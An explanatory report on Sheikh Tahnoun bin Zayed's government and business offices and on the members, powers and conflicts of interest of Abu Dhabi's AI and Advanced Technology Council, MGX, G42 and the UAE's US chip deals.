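# Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed and the membership of Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council

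## Tahnoun's offices before the council was created (to January 2024)

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan (many sources write Tahnoon) is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. Since January 2024 he has chaired Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC), which sets the emirate's policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. When he became its chairman, he already held a federal security post and the title of deputy ruler, and chaired six banks, funds and companies.

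### The government of Abu Dhabi

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, which united in December 1971 after the end of a British protectorate. Each emirate has its own hereditary Ruler, local government and courts. The seven Rulers form the federal Supreme Council, which elects one of them president for a five-year term, renewable without limit. In practice the presidency has stayed with Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate. According to ADQ's *Base Prospectus* (2024), a document for bond investors, Abu Dhabi has about 95 per cent of the country's crude oil reserves and provides most of the federal budget.

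Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed has been both Ruler of Abu Dhabi and president of the UAE since his predecessor, Sheikh Khalifa, died in 2022. As president he fills federal posts by federal decree, and as Ruler he fills Abu Dhabi posts by Emiri decree or by a resolution of a body he chairs. The post of national security adviser is federal, while those of deputy ruler, AIATC chair and chair of Abu Dhabi's state funds belong to the emirate. Lists of Tahnoun's roles tend to mix federal and Abu Dhabi posts, which is understandable because Sheikh Mohamed can sign both kinds of appointment.

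All executive authority in Abu Dhabi derives from the Ruler. Below him is the Executive Council. He appoints its members, and the crown prince chairs it. Since 2020 the emirate has had a separate body for money and oil, the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs. The law that created it gave it the Executive Council's former powers over the national oil company and three state investors (ADIA, ADQ and Mubadala). The Ruler chairs the Supreme Council, the crown prince is vice-chairman, and Tahnoun is a member. The Supreme Council appoints the boards of ADIA and ADQ.

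Departments, authorities and councils rank below these bodies. Departments run the administration, and authorities manage resources. ADQ describes the councils, which would later include the AIATC, as controlling bodies that set and monitor policies, regulations and standards for particular sectors or projects.

### The offices, in order

The table lists the offices Tahnoun held when the council was created. For three of the companies, the public records used here give only a date by which he was chairman.

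| Office | Held from | Level or type of owner |
|---|---|---|
| National security adviser | February 2016 | Federal government |
| Chair, First Abu Dhabi Bank | On the board from March 2017 | Listed company |
| Chair, ADQ | April 2019 | Abu Dhabi government |
| Chair, IHC | By 2021 | Listed company |
| Chair, Royal Group | By 2021 | Private company |
| Chair, G42 | By January 2024 | Private company |
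| Chair, ADIA | March 2023 | Abu Dhabi government |
| Deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi | March 2023 | Abu Dhabi government |

Tahnoun's first office was in security. Emirates 24/7's *President appoints Tahnoun bin Zayed as Deputy National Security Advisor* reports that President Khalifa issued a federal decree appointing him deputy national security adviser, with the rank of minister. The appointment was probably in March 2013, because Emirates 24/7 carried the news together with an item on an Arab League summit due in Doha at the end of the same month, and that summit took place in March 2013. Gulf States Newsletter's *UAE* (2019) dates the appointment to March 2014.

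President Khalifa promoted Tahnoun to National Security Advisor in 2016. *President names Tahnoun bin Zayed as National Security Advisor* (2016), dated 14 February, is the announcement as published by the state-run Emirates News Agency. The UAE Cabinet's version has the same title and wording. The two-sentence text states that the adviser reports directly to the chairman of the Supreme Council for National Security, a post Khalifa then held, but does not define the adviser's powers.

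A day after Tahnoun's appointment as adviser, Khaled bin Mohamed, the Ruler's son and now crown prince, became head of national security, also with ministerial rank, according to The National's *Sheikh Khalid bin Mohammed appointed head of national security*. Tahnoun's title therefore does not imply command of the security services. His work as adviser has extended to diplomacy. *Abu Dhabi shakes up wealth funds with top royals chairing*, a March 2023 news report, credits him with handling sensitive foreign policy files and describes him as one of the president's most trusted advisers.

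Tahnoun's first large financial chairmanship was at First Abu Dhabi Bank, a publicly traded commercial bank formed by the merger of two older Abu Dhabi banks. It is the country's biggest lender. The bank's *Board of Directors* dates his board membership from 31 March 2017. Its *FAB achieves record 2023 with AED 16.4bln net profit, proposes 50% payout* reports total assets of AED 1.2 trillion at the end of 2023, or roughly $318 billion in the bank's dollar version of the same results. Those assets are mostly loans and securities set against what the bank owes its depositors, so the figure is not comparable with the wealth of a sovereign fund.

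Tahnoun took the oath as a member of Abu Dhabi's Executive Council on 10 March 2019, after an Emiri decree in January, Gulf States Newsletter reported at the time. He became chairman of ADQ that April.

ADQ was then a year old. The Abu Dhabi government, its sole ultimate owner, had set it up in 2018 as a holding company for businesses that supply the emirate with power, water, transport, food and health care, and much of its growth came from the transfer of companies that the state already owned. Etihad Airways moved across in October 2022. By the end of 2023 ADQ had more than 25 portfolio companies, over 85,000 employees and total assets of AED 720.5 billion, about $196 billion at the fixed exchange rate. Those companies accounted for some 12 per cent of Abu Dhabi's economic output that year. (Tahnoun no longer has this chair: another state fund absorbed ADQ in January 2026.)

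Tahnoun also chaired three companies outside the state's formal list of funds. One is International Holding Company (IHC), a conglomerate listed on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange that buys and runs businesses across many industries. IHC's *Annual Report 2022* opens with a message from Tahnoun as chairman. For 2023, IHC reported revenue of AED 60.1 billion (about $16 billion) and net profit of AED 32.95 billion.

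Royal Group is also a conglomerate, but it is private and doesn't have to publish accounts as a listed company does, so its size is harder to determine. The Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute's *Sheikh Tahnoun Named as New Chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority* (2023) names Tahnoun as its head, and ADQ lists him as its chairman.

G42, the youngest of the three, is the most important for AI. Founded in 2018 and also private, it develops AI systems and provides cloud computing. Its former ties to Chinese technology firms later became an issue in its dealings with the US government.

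Outsiders have had to guess how these businesses fit together. *Doing Business with Sheikh Tahnoon*, published in Whale Hunting, a newsletter by investigative journalists, calls Royal Group, ADQ, IHC and G42 "affiliated and intermixed" and doubts that anyone will ever fully separate them. As a description of ownership, this goes too far for ADQ, whose prospectus states that the government is the only shareholder behind it. There is much less evidence for checking the claim about the private companies.

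Critics have alleged a connection between business and security, and an Emirati newspaper has described one too. When Tahnoun became deputy ruler, *Sheikh Tahnoun*, Al Amir's profile in Gulf News, described the business portfolio he managed as supporting the country's national security interests. Al Amir plainly meant this as praise.

Tahnoun took on the last two of these offices within three weeks of each other. On 9 March 2023 the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs reconstituted the board of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) with Tahnoun as chairman. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's official notice, *Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs issues a resolution to restructure*, lists six other directors, including Khaled bin Mohamed and two more of the president's brothers.

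ADIA, the largest of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, belongs to the emirate's government and invests its surplus revenue, mainly abroad. *Abu Dhabi shakes up wealth funds with top royals chairing* gives two estimates of its assets from that month, which differ by about the size of ADQ: $993 billion from the research firm Global SWF and $790 billion from the Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute.

ADIA's previous chairman was President Khalifa, which suggests the importance of the post. After Khalifa's death, the chair went to Tahnoun rather than to the new president. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Reshuffles Boards of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2023) reported that the appointment consolidated the power of Tahnoun, who was already national security adviser and head of the country's largest bank. In the same reshuffle, Tahnoun's brother Sheikh Mansour became chairman of Mubadala, so the state funds did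 not all go to one person.

On 29 March Mohamed bin Zayed made Tahnoun a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, the UAE President issues* (2023) states that he acted as the emirate's ruler. It covers two Emiri decrees, one for Tahnoun and one for his brother Hazza, and mentions no duties. Tahnoun kept his security post, and The National's *Profile* (2023) describes the new title as an addition to it.

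### What a chair decides

The rules of the state investors that Tahnoun chairs do not let him personally direct everything they do. Of these investors, ADQ has published its rules in the most detail.

The law that established ADQ assigns its management to a board of at least five directors. The board had nine in April 2024. It approves the group's strategy, business plans and annual budgets, can borrow money and pledge assets, and reviews large investments that the executives have already approved or endorsed. It must meet at least four times a year, with a majority of directors present.

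ADQ describes these powers as belonging to the board as a whole. The only formal act it reserves for the chairman is granting a power of attorney to the managing director and chief executive, Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi, who uses it to represent the company and supervise its affairs. An executive committee, which met six times in 2023, can also exercise the board's powers. The board's vice-chairman, Jassem Al Zaabi, chaired the committee, and Tahnoun did not sit on it. Al Zaabi also headed the emirate's finance department and was a director of both ADIA and First Abu Dhabi Bank, so Tahnoun was not the only link between these bodies.

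The government also limits the board's power, because it controls any decision that needs a shareholder's consent. ADQ warned bond investors that its board might weigh the benefit to Abu Dhabi and its citizens as well as profit. A director with an interest in a transaction must disclose the interest and may not vote on the transaction. This rule is the most likely to matter for a chairman who leads so many other organisations. However, ADQ stated that its directors had no conflicts between their duties to ADQ and their other duties or private interests, apart from roles in companies of its own group.

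ADIA divides the work in much the same way. According to its *Annual Review 2023*, the board sets the strategy and the balance of risk and return, and meets periodically to review performance. The managing director, Sheikh Hamed bin Zayed, carries out the strategy and is responsible for investments and operations. ADIA's chairman therefore has a say in how much risk the fund takes, but the managing director and those under him choose particular investments.

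The companies have their own executives. Tahnoun is a non-executive director of First Abu Dhabi Bank, one with no part in daily management, and other directors chair its audit, risk and pay committees. Syed Basar Shueb has been chief executive of IHC since July 2019, and Peng Xiao was chief executive of G42 when the council began.

The powers described above are formal ones. As chairman, Tahnoun may well have more influence on the board than the articles of association provide for, because he is the Ruler's brother and sits on the council that appoints the other directors. The extent of that influence cannot be determined from the prospectus and the annual reviews.

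### January 2024

Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) introduced the new chairman on 22 January 2024 as national security adviser and chair of ADIA, ADQ, IHC and G42. The list was correct for that day but left out the bank, Royal Group and the title of deputy ruler. Tahnoun was therefore already advising on national security while chairing the emirate's main AI company and two of its largest state investors. None of those offices carried a formal mandate to set AI policy. A separate body, the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), had been responsible for research and development policy since 2020, with Faisal Al Bannai as its secretary general.

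## The council's creation and its members (January 2024 to October 2025)

Sheikh Mohamed, acting as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, created the AIATC by law on 22 January 2024. He appointed its first six members in a separate resolution, with Tahnoun as chairman and Crown Prince Khaled bin Mohamed as vice-chairman. Gulf Today's *UAE President establishes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) identified Tahnoun as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, a title that fits a council belonging to the emirate.

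The Ruler appoints the council's members by resolution, so he has been able to change the membership without amending the law. He did so in February and October 2025, each time reissuing the whole list, a step the government calls reconstitution. He could have dropped members by leaving their names off, but by October 2025 he had only added names.

### The founding law

According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's official summary of the law, the council is to develop and implement policies and strategies for research, infrastructure and investment in AI and advanced technology in Abu Dhabi, and to draw up plans and research programmes with local and foreign partners. The office also links the council to the growth of an economy that no longer depends on oil and gas.

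Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Law Establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, gives a longer list of functions. It includes planning financing as well as research, choosing investment priorities, launching investment and research projects, and developing the digital infrastructure to support them. (The database wrongly files this Abu Dhabi law as a national measure.) On this account, the council can start projects as well as advise on them, and it soon did. On 11 March 2024, seven weeks after the council's creation, it announced the investment company MGX, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

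The extent of the council's authority is harder to determine because official descriptions vary. In January 2024 the Abu Dhabi Media Office referred to developing and implementing policies, and in February 2025 it added "regulating" them. Its report of a council meeting that October, *In the presence of Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Tahnoon bin Zayed* (2025), described the council as responsible for "proposing targeted policies". A regulator can bind companies and departments, while a body that proposes policies needs someone else to adopt them. The media office mentioned no amendment to the law, so the differences most likely come from loose drafting in the press releases. Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* (2025) went further than the official versions and gave the council "ultimate responsibility" for strategic investments in government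 transformation and the emirate's digital ecosystem.

The law's full text would settle the point, but it is not widely available. The Arab Lawyers Network's *Legislative Activity in the United Arab Emirates during 2024* (2024), an Arabic list of the year's legislation, identifies it as Law No. 3 of 2024 but gives only the title. Abu Dhabi normally publishes new laws in a monthly gazette, according to the Abu Dhabi Government's *Policies and Legislations*. The February 2024 issue of the Abu Dhabi Government's *Official Gazette* (2024) contains no laws, and the March issue starts with Law No. 4. If the gazette carried Law No. 3, it was probably in the January issue, which is hard to find online.

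The missing text may reflect a gap in the online archive rather than an attempt by the government to keep the law secret. When the government set up ATRC, the older research council, it published the founding law in English in Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2020), together with the resolutions that formed the board and appointed the secretary general. Still, much less information is available about the AIATC's rules than about ATRC's.

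The Arab Lawyers Network's list records Law No. 3 as neither amending nor repealing any other law, so the creation of the AIATC left ATRC's own law in place. Abu Dhabi then had two councils with a role in research policy. The public summary does not explain how they divide the work. Middle East AI News argued at the time that the AIATC brought technology policy closer to the Ruler and the Executive Council.

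### Rules that remain unknown

The press summary includes no term of office, so members might serve for a fixed number of years or until the Ruler issues another list. It also includes no quorum or voting rule, so it is unclear whether Tahnoun needs a majority or can decide alone after hearing the others.

It also does not identify the body to which the council reports. Khaled chairs the higher-ranking Executive Council but is Tahnoun's vice-chairman on the AIATC. If the AIATC answers to the Executive Council, Tahnoun reports to a body led by his own deputy. If it answers directly to the Ruler, it is more independent of the rest of the emirate's government than an ordinary council would be.

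The most important gap concerns conflicts of interest. The council's investment priorities can affect which organisations receive public money, and several members run organisations that might receive it. The AIATC's law may well contain a rule like ADQ's, which bars directors from voting on transactions they have an interest in. Without the text, nobody outside the council can check whether, for example, Peng Xiao would have to leave the room while it discussed a contract for G42, the company he runs.

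### Three lists of members

The Ruler first named six members, including the chairman and vice-chairman. He raised the number to nine on 12 February 2025, the date given in *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025), a notice from the law firm Akin. The media office announced a further increase to eleven on 23 October 2025, according to The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*.

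The official announcements name the members but give almost none of their posts. Middle East AI News, a trade newsletter, gave most of the missing posts in its October article and in *Abu Dhabi reconstitutes AI policy council* (2025). ADQ's prospectus confirms the posts of Jassem Al Zaabi and Mohamed Hassan Al Suwaidi, whose name ADQ spells Alsuwaidi. The posts of Ahmed Al Mazrouei, Humaid Abushibs and Ahmed Al Kuttab are taken from the newsletter alone.

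| Member | Joined | Main office when appointed | Kind of body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tahnoun bin Zayed (chairman) | January 2024 | Deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser | Royal family |
| Khaled bin Mohamed (vice-chairman) | January 2024 | Crown prince and chairman of the Executive Council | Royal family |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | January 2024 | Chief executive of Mubadala | State investor |
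| Jassem Al Zaabi | January 2024 | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance | Government department |
| Faisal Al Bannai | January 2024 | Secretary general of ATRC | Research body |
| Peng Xiao | January 2024 | Chief executive of G42 | Technology company |
| Ahmed Al Mazrouei | February 2025 | Chairman of the President's Office for Strategic Affairs | President's office |
| Sultan Al Jaber | February 2025 | Minister of Industry and Advanced Technology | Federal ministry |
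| Mohamed Hassan Al Suwaidi | February 2025 | Chief executive of ADQ and federal minister of investment | State investor |
| Humaid Abushibs | October 2025 | President of the UAE Accountability Authority | Audit authority |
| Ahmed Al Kuttab | October 2025 | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement | Government department |

Some members held more than one post. Al Zaabi also chaired the telecoms group e&. Al Bannai chaired EDGE, Abu Dhabi's state defence technology group, so he linked the council to the arms industry as well as to the research laboratories. Al Jaber ran both his ministry and the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC).

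The original council had four members from outside the ruling family, and each controlled something an AI programme needs. Al Mubarak controlled a sovereign wealth fund, Al Zaabi the emirate's budget, Al Bannai research institutes, and Peng Xiao an AI and cloud company. Most ordinary government bodies had no representative on the council.

The three members added in February 2025 brought more of the federal government and a second state investor onto the council. Al Suwaidi, the federal minister responsible for investment and chief executive of ADQ, joined ADQ's chairman, Tahnoun, and its vice-chairman, Al Zaabi. Al Jaber's ministry covers advanced technology for the whole country. Al Mazrouei chaired both the Abu Dhabi Executive Office and the President's Office for Strategic Affairs. The latter office was new. The Arab Lawyers Network lists the federal decree that created it among the legislation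 of 2024.

Al Kuttab's appointment in October is easy to explain, because he would have to carry out much of Abu Dhabi's digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 and was also on ATRC's board. The strategy aims to make Abu Dhabi's government the first in the world to be "fully AI-native", which would mean building AI into all of public administration. Middle East AI News suggested that the Ruler enlarged the council to align it with such plans. The Department of Government Enablement provides digital public services and helps other government bodies with staff and digitisation, according to *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, Mohamed bin Zayed issues*, an Emirates 24/7 report on the law that created the department.

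The same explanation fits Abushibs less well, because his authority is the federal audit body. The media office gave no reason for his appointment. His presence could make it easier to track public money from the moment the council commits it. It could also weaken the audit, because an official who helped approve a programme is poorly placed to judge it afterwards. Which effect is stronger depends on whether he votes on policy or attends mainly as an overseer, and the government has not explained his role.

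By October 2025 at least six of the eleven members held federal posts: Tahnoun, Al Mazrouei, Al Jaber, Al Suwaidi, Abushibs and Al Bannai, who had become an adviser to the president in April 2024. That is a high proportion for a body with formal authority in only one emirate. This overlap makes the council a convenient place to settle matters that involve both the federal and emirate governments, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell in which capacity a member is acting.

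Many of the members also worked with Tahnoun outside the council. Peng Xiao and Al Suwaidi each ran an organisation whose board he chaired, and Al Mubarak and Al Zaabi sat with him on the board of MGX. Some members therefore had reasons beyond the council's business not to oppose its chairman. But the Ruler chose each of them by name, and several had enough standing of their own to disagree. There is no public account of the council's discussions, so it is not publicly known whether they ever did.

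### Bodies without a seat

The most conspicuous absentee is Omar Sultan Al Olama, the federal minister of state for artificial intelligence. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the head of the UAE's cybersecurity council, is also missing. mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President attends artificial intelligence session alongside ministers officials* (2025) reported that November that both took part in a session on AI that the president attended, so they still had a part in national AI policy. The Ruler had by then appointed two federal ministers, Al Jaber and Al Suwaidi, and the head of the federal audit body, Abushibs, so holding a federal post does not seem to explain why he left Al Olama and Al Kuwaiti off an Abu Dhabi council. A better explanation may be that Al Jaber and Al Suwaidi also ran large Abu Dhabi companies, although this does not account for Abushibs.

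The emirate's health department has no seat either, even though hospitals are an obvious place to use AI. No member represents a data protection regulator, a court or an elected assembly, and none is an independent scientist. Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is linked to the council through Al Mubarak, who chairs its trustees, but none of its researchers is a member.

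G42 is the only private technology company whose chief executive sits on the council, so its competitors, domestic or foreign, have to make their case from outside. The people who finance, build and buy AI for the state are well represented, but the council has few members who might object to a particular use of it. This is a natural choice for a council meant to attract investment, but a weakness if the council also regulates, as the media office wrote in February 2025 that it does.

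### The secretary general

In October 2025 the Abu Dhabi Media Office named Al Mubarak as the council's secretary general. Its announcements of January 2024 and February 2025 had listed him only as a member. The role may have begun with the October resolution, or he may have held it earlier without the media office mentioning it. His name came directly after those of the two sheikhs in all three lists, which suggests that he was the senior ordinary member from the start but is weak evidence of whether he was already secretary general. Middle East AI News left the title out of its October article.

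A secretary general normally prepares meetings and follows up on decisions. The government has not published a description of the job at the AIATC, but if it follows the usual pattern, Al Mubarak has some control over what the council considers and what happens after it decides. He also runs one of the emirate's main sovereign wealth funds and chairs the Executive Affairs Authority, a government policy agency. The National identified him as the authority's chairman when it reported his role on the council.

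The media office named no deputy secretary general or other staff in its three announcements. The council therefore probably relies on the organisations its members lead to write its papers and check the progress of its projects. That would avoid creating another bureaucracy, but it would also mean that members get much of their information about a project from the body responsible for it.

### The council at work

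The Abu Dhabi Media Office reported that Tahnoun chaired the council's June 2025 meeting and that all eight other members at the time attended, including Khaled. They reviewed AI projects, investments and research in the emirate. They also discussed investment opportunities abroad, ways to attract leading AI companies and skilled people, and how to use new technology to improve public services. Tahnoun restated that the council's main purpose was to develop and implement policies and strategies, including programmes for funding, investment and research.

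Members then heard updates on projects at ADQ, ATRC and e&. Each had its head or chairman on the council: Tahnoun and Al Suwaidi for ADQ, Al Bannai for ATRC, and Al Zaabi for e&. These members were therefore supervising projects they were also responsible for carrying out. This is an efficient way to coordinate a programme, since whoever has to act on a request is already in the room, but it is less suited to finding out whether a project has gone wrong.

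The media office did not report a vote, a sum of money or a new policy. There is no independent account to compare with its version, as Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, carried the passages on the updates and attendance almost word for word. The council may have made decisions and kept them private, or it may have used the meeting mainly to keep its members informed while the boards of the funds and companies made the real decisions.

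The briefings at the October 2025 meeting covered ADQ again, along with ADNOC, the Department of Government Enablement and MBZUAI. Council members led these organisations too. Al Jaber led ADNOC, Al Mubarak chaired MBZUAI's trustees, and Al Kuttab, who joined the council that month, led the department.

Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, an index of its releases about the council, includes an announcement that Tahnoun had issued a resolution reconstituting MBZUAI's board of trustees under Al Mubarak. The announcement's inclusion suggests that Tahnoun acted as chairman of the AIATC. If so, the chairman has a power over the emirate's AI university that the published summary of Law No. 3 does not mention. That power might come from another 2024 law, which amended the university's founding law, but the Arab Lawyers Network's list again gives only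 the title.

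## AI investment and American chips: the chair's several roles in use (2024 to 2026)

The AIATC's first big project was MGX, an investment company that Tahnoun also chairs. In the same period, the US government was deciding whether to let G42, another of his companies, have advanced American chips. In both cases, his public offices overlapped with a business he led, and it is often unclear which office he was acting in.

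### MGX

When the council announced MGX in March 2024, it said the company would invest in semiconductors, AI infrastructure such as data centres, and AI models and their applications. The announcement on G42's website quotes Tahnoun as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chair of the council, and also names him as chairman of MGX.

The council and the company had much the same leadership.

| Person | Role at MGX | Role on the council |
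|---|---|---|
| Tahnoun bin Zayed | Chairman | Chairman |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Vice-chairman | Member, and secretary general by October 2025 |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Director | Member |
| Peng Xiao | Director | Member |
| Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi | Director and chief executive | None |
| Martin Edelman | Director, joined after the launch | None |

Four of the six original council members, all but Crown Prince Khaled and Faisal Al Bannai, sat on MGX's first board of five. The fifth director, Al Idrissi, came from Mubadala, where he ran direct investments. By the board's second meeting, the Abu Dhabi Media Office also listed Edelman as a director. The overlap makes it easy for MGX to follow the council's strategy, but it leaves its directors poorly placed to question that strategy, since most of them helped to set it.

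The Edge Malaysia reported, citing unnamed sources, that new capital from Abu Dhabi's government would pay for MGX's early deals, while Mubadala and G42 kept their existing portfolios. By 2026 MGX was also managing outside money. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that the company had raised nearly $50 billion for a single fund from regional sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and other large institutions. The fund closed on 1 July at $49 billion, above its $45 billion target, according to *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI* (Tolomia, 2026).

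Outside investors may restrain Tahnoun, as MGX's chairman, more than a government shareholder would, because they have no reason to accept a lower return to advance Abu Dhabi's AI policy. But MGX described its backers only by region, so its Gulf investors could include ADIA, which Tahnoun also chairs.

MGX has used its money to buy into the American AI industry. It has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and joined the purchase of Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. It was also a founding partner in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for data centres in the United States, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*

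On 19 October 2026 Tahnoun chaired MGX's third board meeting of the year. Al Bayan, a Dubai newspaper, carried the state news agency's report, which refers to him as deputy ruler and chairman of MGX and mentions neither the council nor his security post. Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi, Peng Xiao and Edelman attended. The board reviewed MGX's part in a $65 billion funding round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and its investments in SpaceX and the software company Databricks. It also discussed ways to return cash early to MGX's investors. This was ordinary business for an investment company, and Tahnoun was plainly acting as its chairman.

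### G42 and its Chinese suppliers

Tahnoun's position is harder to define in G42's dealings with Washington, where the security questions were about his own company. US officials feared that American technology might reach Beijing through G42, because the company had done business with Chinese firms and used Chinese telecoms equipment.

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that the CIA had sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess G42. He worked under diplomatic cover at the US embassy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, a summary of the Journal's investigation. He examined the company's partners, security practices and leaders, including Peng Xiao, and part of the mission concerned Tahnoun.

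Emirati officials then began to learn through the CIA officer what Washington wanted G42 to do before it could have sensitive technology. G42 reduced its exposure to China, replaced Chinese equipment and accepted extra security and compliance requirements. Outlook India, also drawing on the Journal, reports that Alan Estevez, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, toured G42's headquarters and met Tahnoun's chief of staff. In June 2024 Tahnoun and the officer flew to Washington on the same private plane.

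In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and the deal included a binding security framework that the companies had discussed with the US and UAE governments. Outlook India presents the investment as a direct result of the process that the CIA officer helped along. The order of events fits that reading but does not prove it, because Microsoft also had commercial reasons to invest.

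Neither account shows which role Tahnoun was acting in when he dealt with the officer. As national security adviser, he had obvious reasons to talk to a foreign intelligence service, but these talks were about the conduct of a company he chaired. His two roles suited Washington because he could promise changes at G42 and also had influence over Emirati security policy. But they also weakened the promise, because a senior Emirati official who might have checked whether G42 made the changes also chaired the company.

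The Microsoft deal remained controversial in the United States. Lawmakers and national security officials warned that advanced chips and AI systems have military and intelligence uses, so any transfer to a country with commercial ties to China was risky. Supporters replied that refusing would push Abu Dhabi towards China.

### The chip agreement and the AI campus

Tahnoun visited Washington in March 2025 and met President Trump, the director of the CIA, the treasury and commerce secretaries, and business leaders. A national security adviser or the chairman of an investment company might hold such meetings, and accounts of the visit do not make clear which role he was in.

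In May the Trump administration pledged to provide the UAE with about 500,000 advanced AI chips a year, according to Outlook India's summary of the Journal's reporting. About 100,000 of those would go to G42 each year. The UAE pledged matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Tahnoun took part in the negotiations. He was presumably acting as an Emirati official, since the agreement was between two governments, but his own company, G42, stood to receive a large share of the chips.

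The agreement came with plans for a joint five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is to build Stargate UAE on the campus, a one-gigawatt computing cluster that is the first part of OpenAI's Stargate programme outside the United States. Tahnoun chairs both G42 and MGX, an investor in OpenAI.

Progress on the campus has been slower than one would expect from the headline figures. In late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts, one twenty-fifth of the planned capacity, had not started operating but were expected to do so before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

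Combs (2026) reported in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* that the chipmaker Nvidia stood by its plans for the region that month despite the war with Iran. By November, Hancock (2026) was arguing in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that turmoil at Nvidia itself could complicate the Abu Dhabi campus.

It is uncertain how many chips have arrived. The 500,000 a year is a pledge, and the main US rule that followed does not state how many chips have been licensed or delivered. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July 2026. It lets Emirati government agencies and eight named US companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence. G42 and its cloud business, Core42, are the only Emirati companies with the same right. Other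 Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need a licence or separate approval.

G42's right expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise. If G42 and Core42 have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep it. The rule does not specify what becoming a US company would involve. Tahnoun might remain G42's chair if the company only changed its legal address, but he might not if control of it were sold.

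The department also said it intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX. A US regulation therefore gives individual treatment to two companies that Tahnoun chairs, although it does not mention him or any of his offices.

The department justified the rule by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the rule to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* described the chip access as recognition of that support. The UAE's help against Iran is a plausible reason for the 2026 rule, but it cannot explain the pledge of May 2025, because the US and Israeli strikes on Iran began only in February 2026.

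### World Liberty Financial

The May 2025 pledge has attracted more suspicion because businesses tied to Tahnoun were dealing at about the same time with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff.

The earlier of two transactions was the last to become public, in February 2026, when The Wall Street Journal published *'Spy Sheikh' Bought Secret Stake in Trump Company*. It reported that Aryam Investment 1, a company linked to Tahnoun, had agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million shortly before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The deal made Aryam the largest shareholder and the only known outside investor. Eric Trump, the president's son, signed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026).

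These reports do not suggest that Tahnoun made the investment in an official capacity. Fortune (2026) reported that the two associates of Tahnoun who signed the deal also held top positions at G42, and that another G42 executive was an adviser to World Liberty, but these shared personnel do not make G42 a party to the purchase.

The second transaction was public from the start. MGX, a firm under Tahnoun's control, was buying a stake in the crypto exchange Binance. The New York Times' *5 Takeaways From The Times's Investigation Into 2 Giant Deals Involving Trump* (2025) describes a $2 billion transaction that used World Liberty's cryptocurrency. According to The Decoder's *NYT: UAE poured billions into Trump-linked crypto firm*, Zach Witkoff, the envoy's son, announced in Dubai in May 2025 that MGX would put $2 billion into World Liberty. The Times's description is more careful, because the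 $2 billion did not buy shares in World Liberty, though World Liberty could earn income on the reserves behind its coins. Tahnoun's role here was chairman of MGX, but it is unknown whether he chose the means of payment.

The White House approved the chip arrangement about two weeks after that announcement. In September 2025 the Times published *In Giant Deals, U.A.E. Got Chips, and Trump Team Got Crypto Riches*, for which its reporters interviewed more than 75 people. The article reported that the two deals were "intertwined" and that some administration staff were concerned about conflicts of interest. World Trade Scanner reprinted it as *Abu Dhabi Gets Nvidia Chips while Trump Co Lands $2bn Crypto Investment*.

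The transactions are well supported. The claim that the administration gave chips in exchange for them is an inference from the timing, the secrecy of the 49 per cent stake and the presence of the same people in both sets of dealings. There are other explanations for the pledge. G42 had been changing its suppliers since the previous administration, the UAE was promising large investments, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department also announced that it was rescinding a broader rule on AI chip exports. These facts do not rule out an improper motive, but the sequence of events alone cannot establish one.

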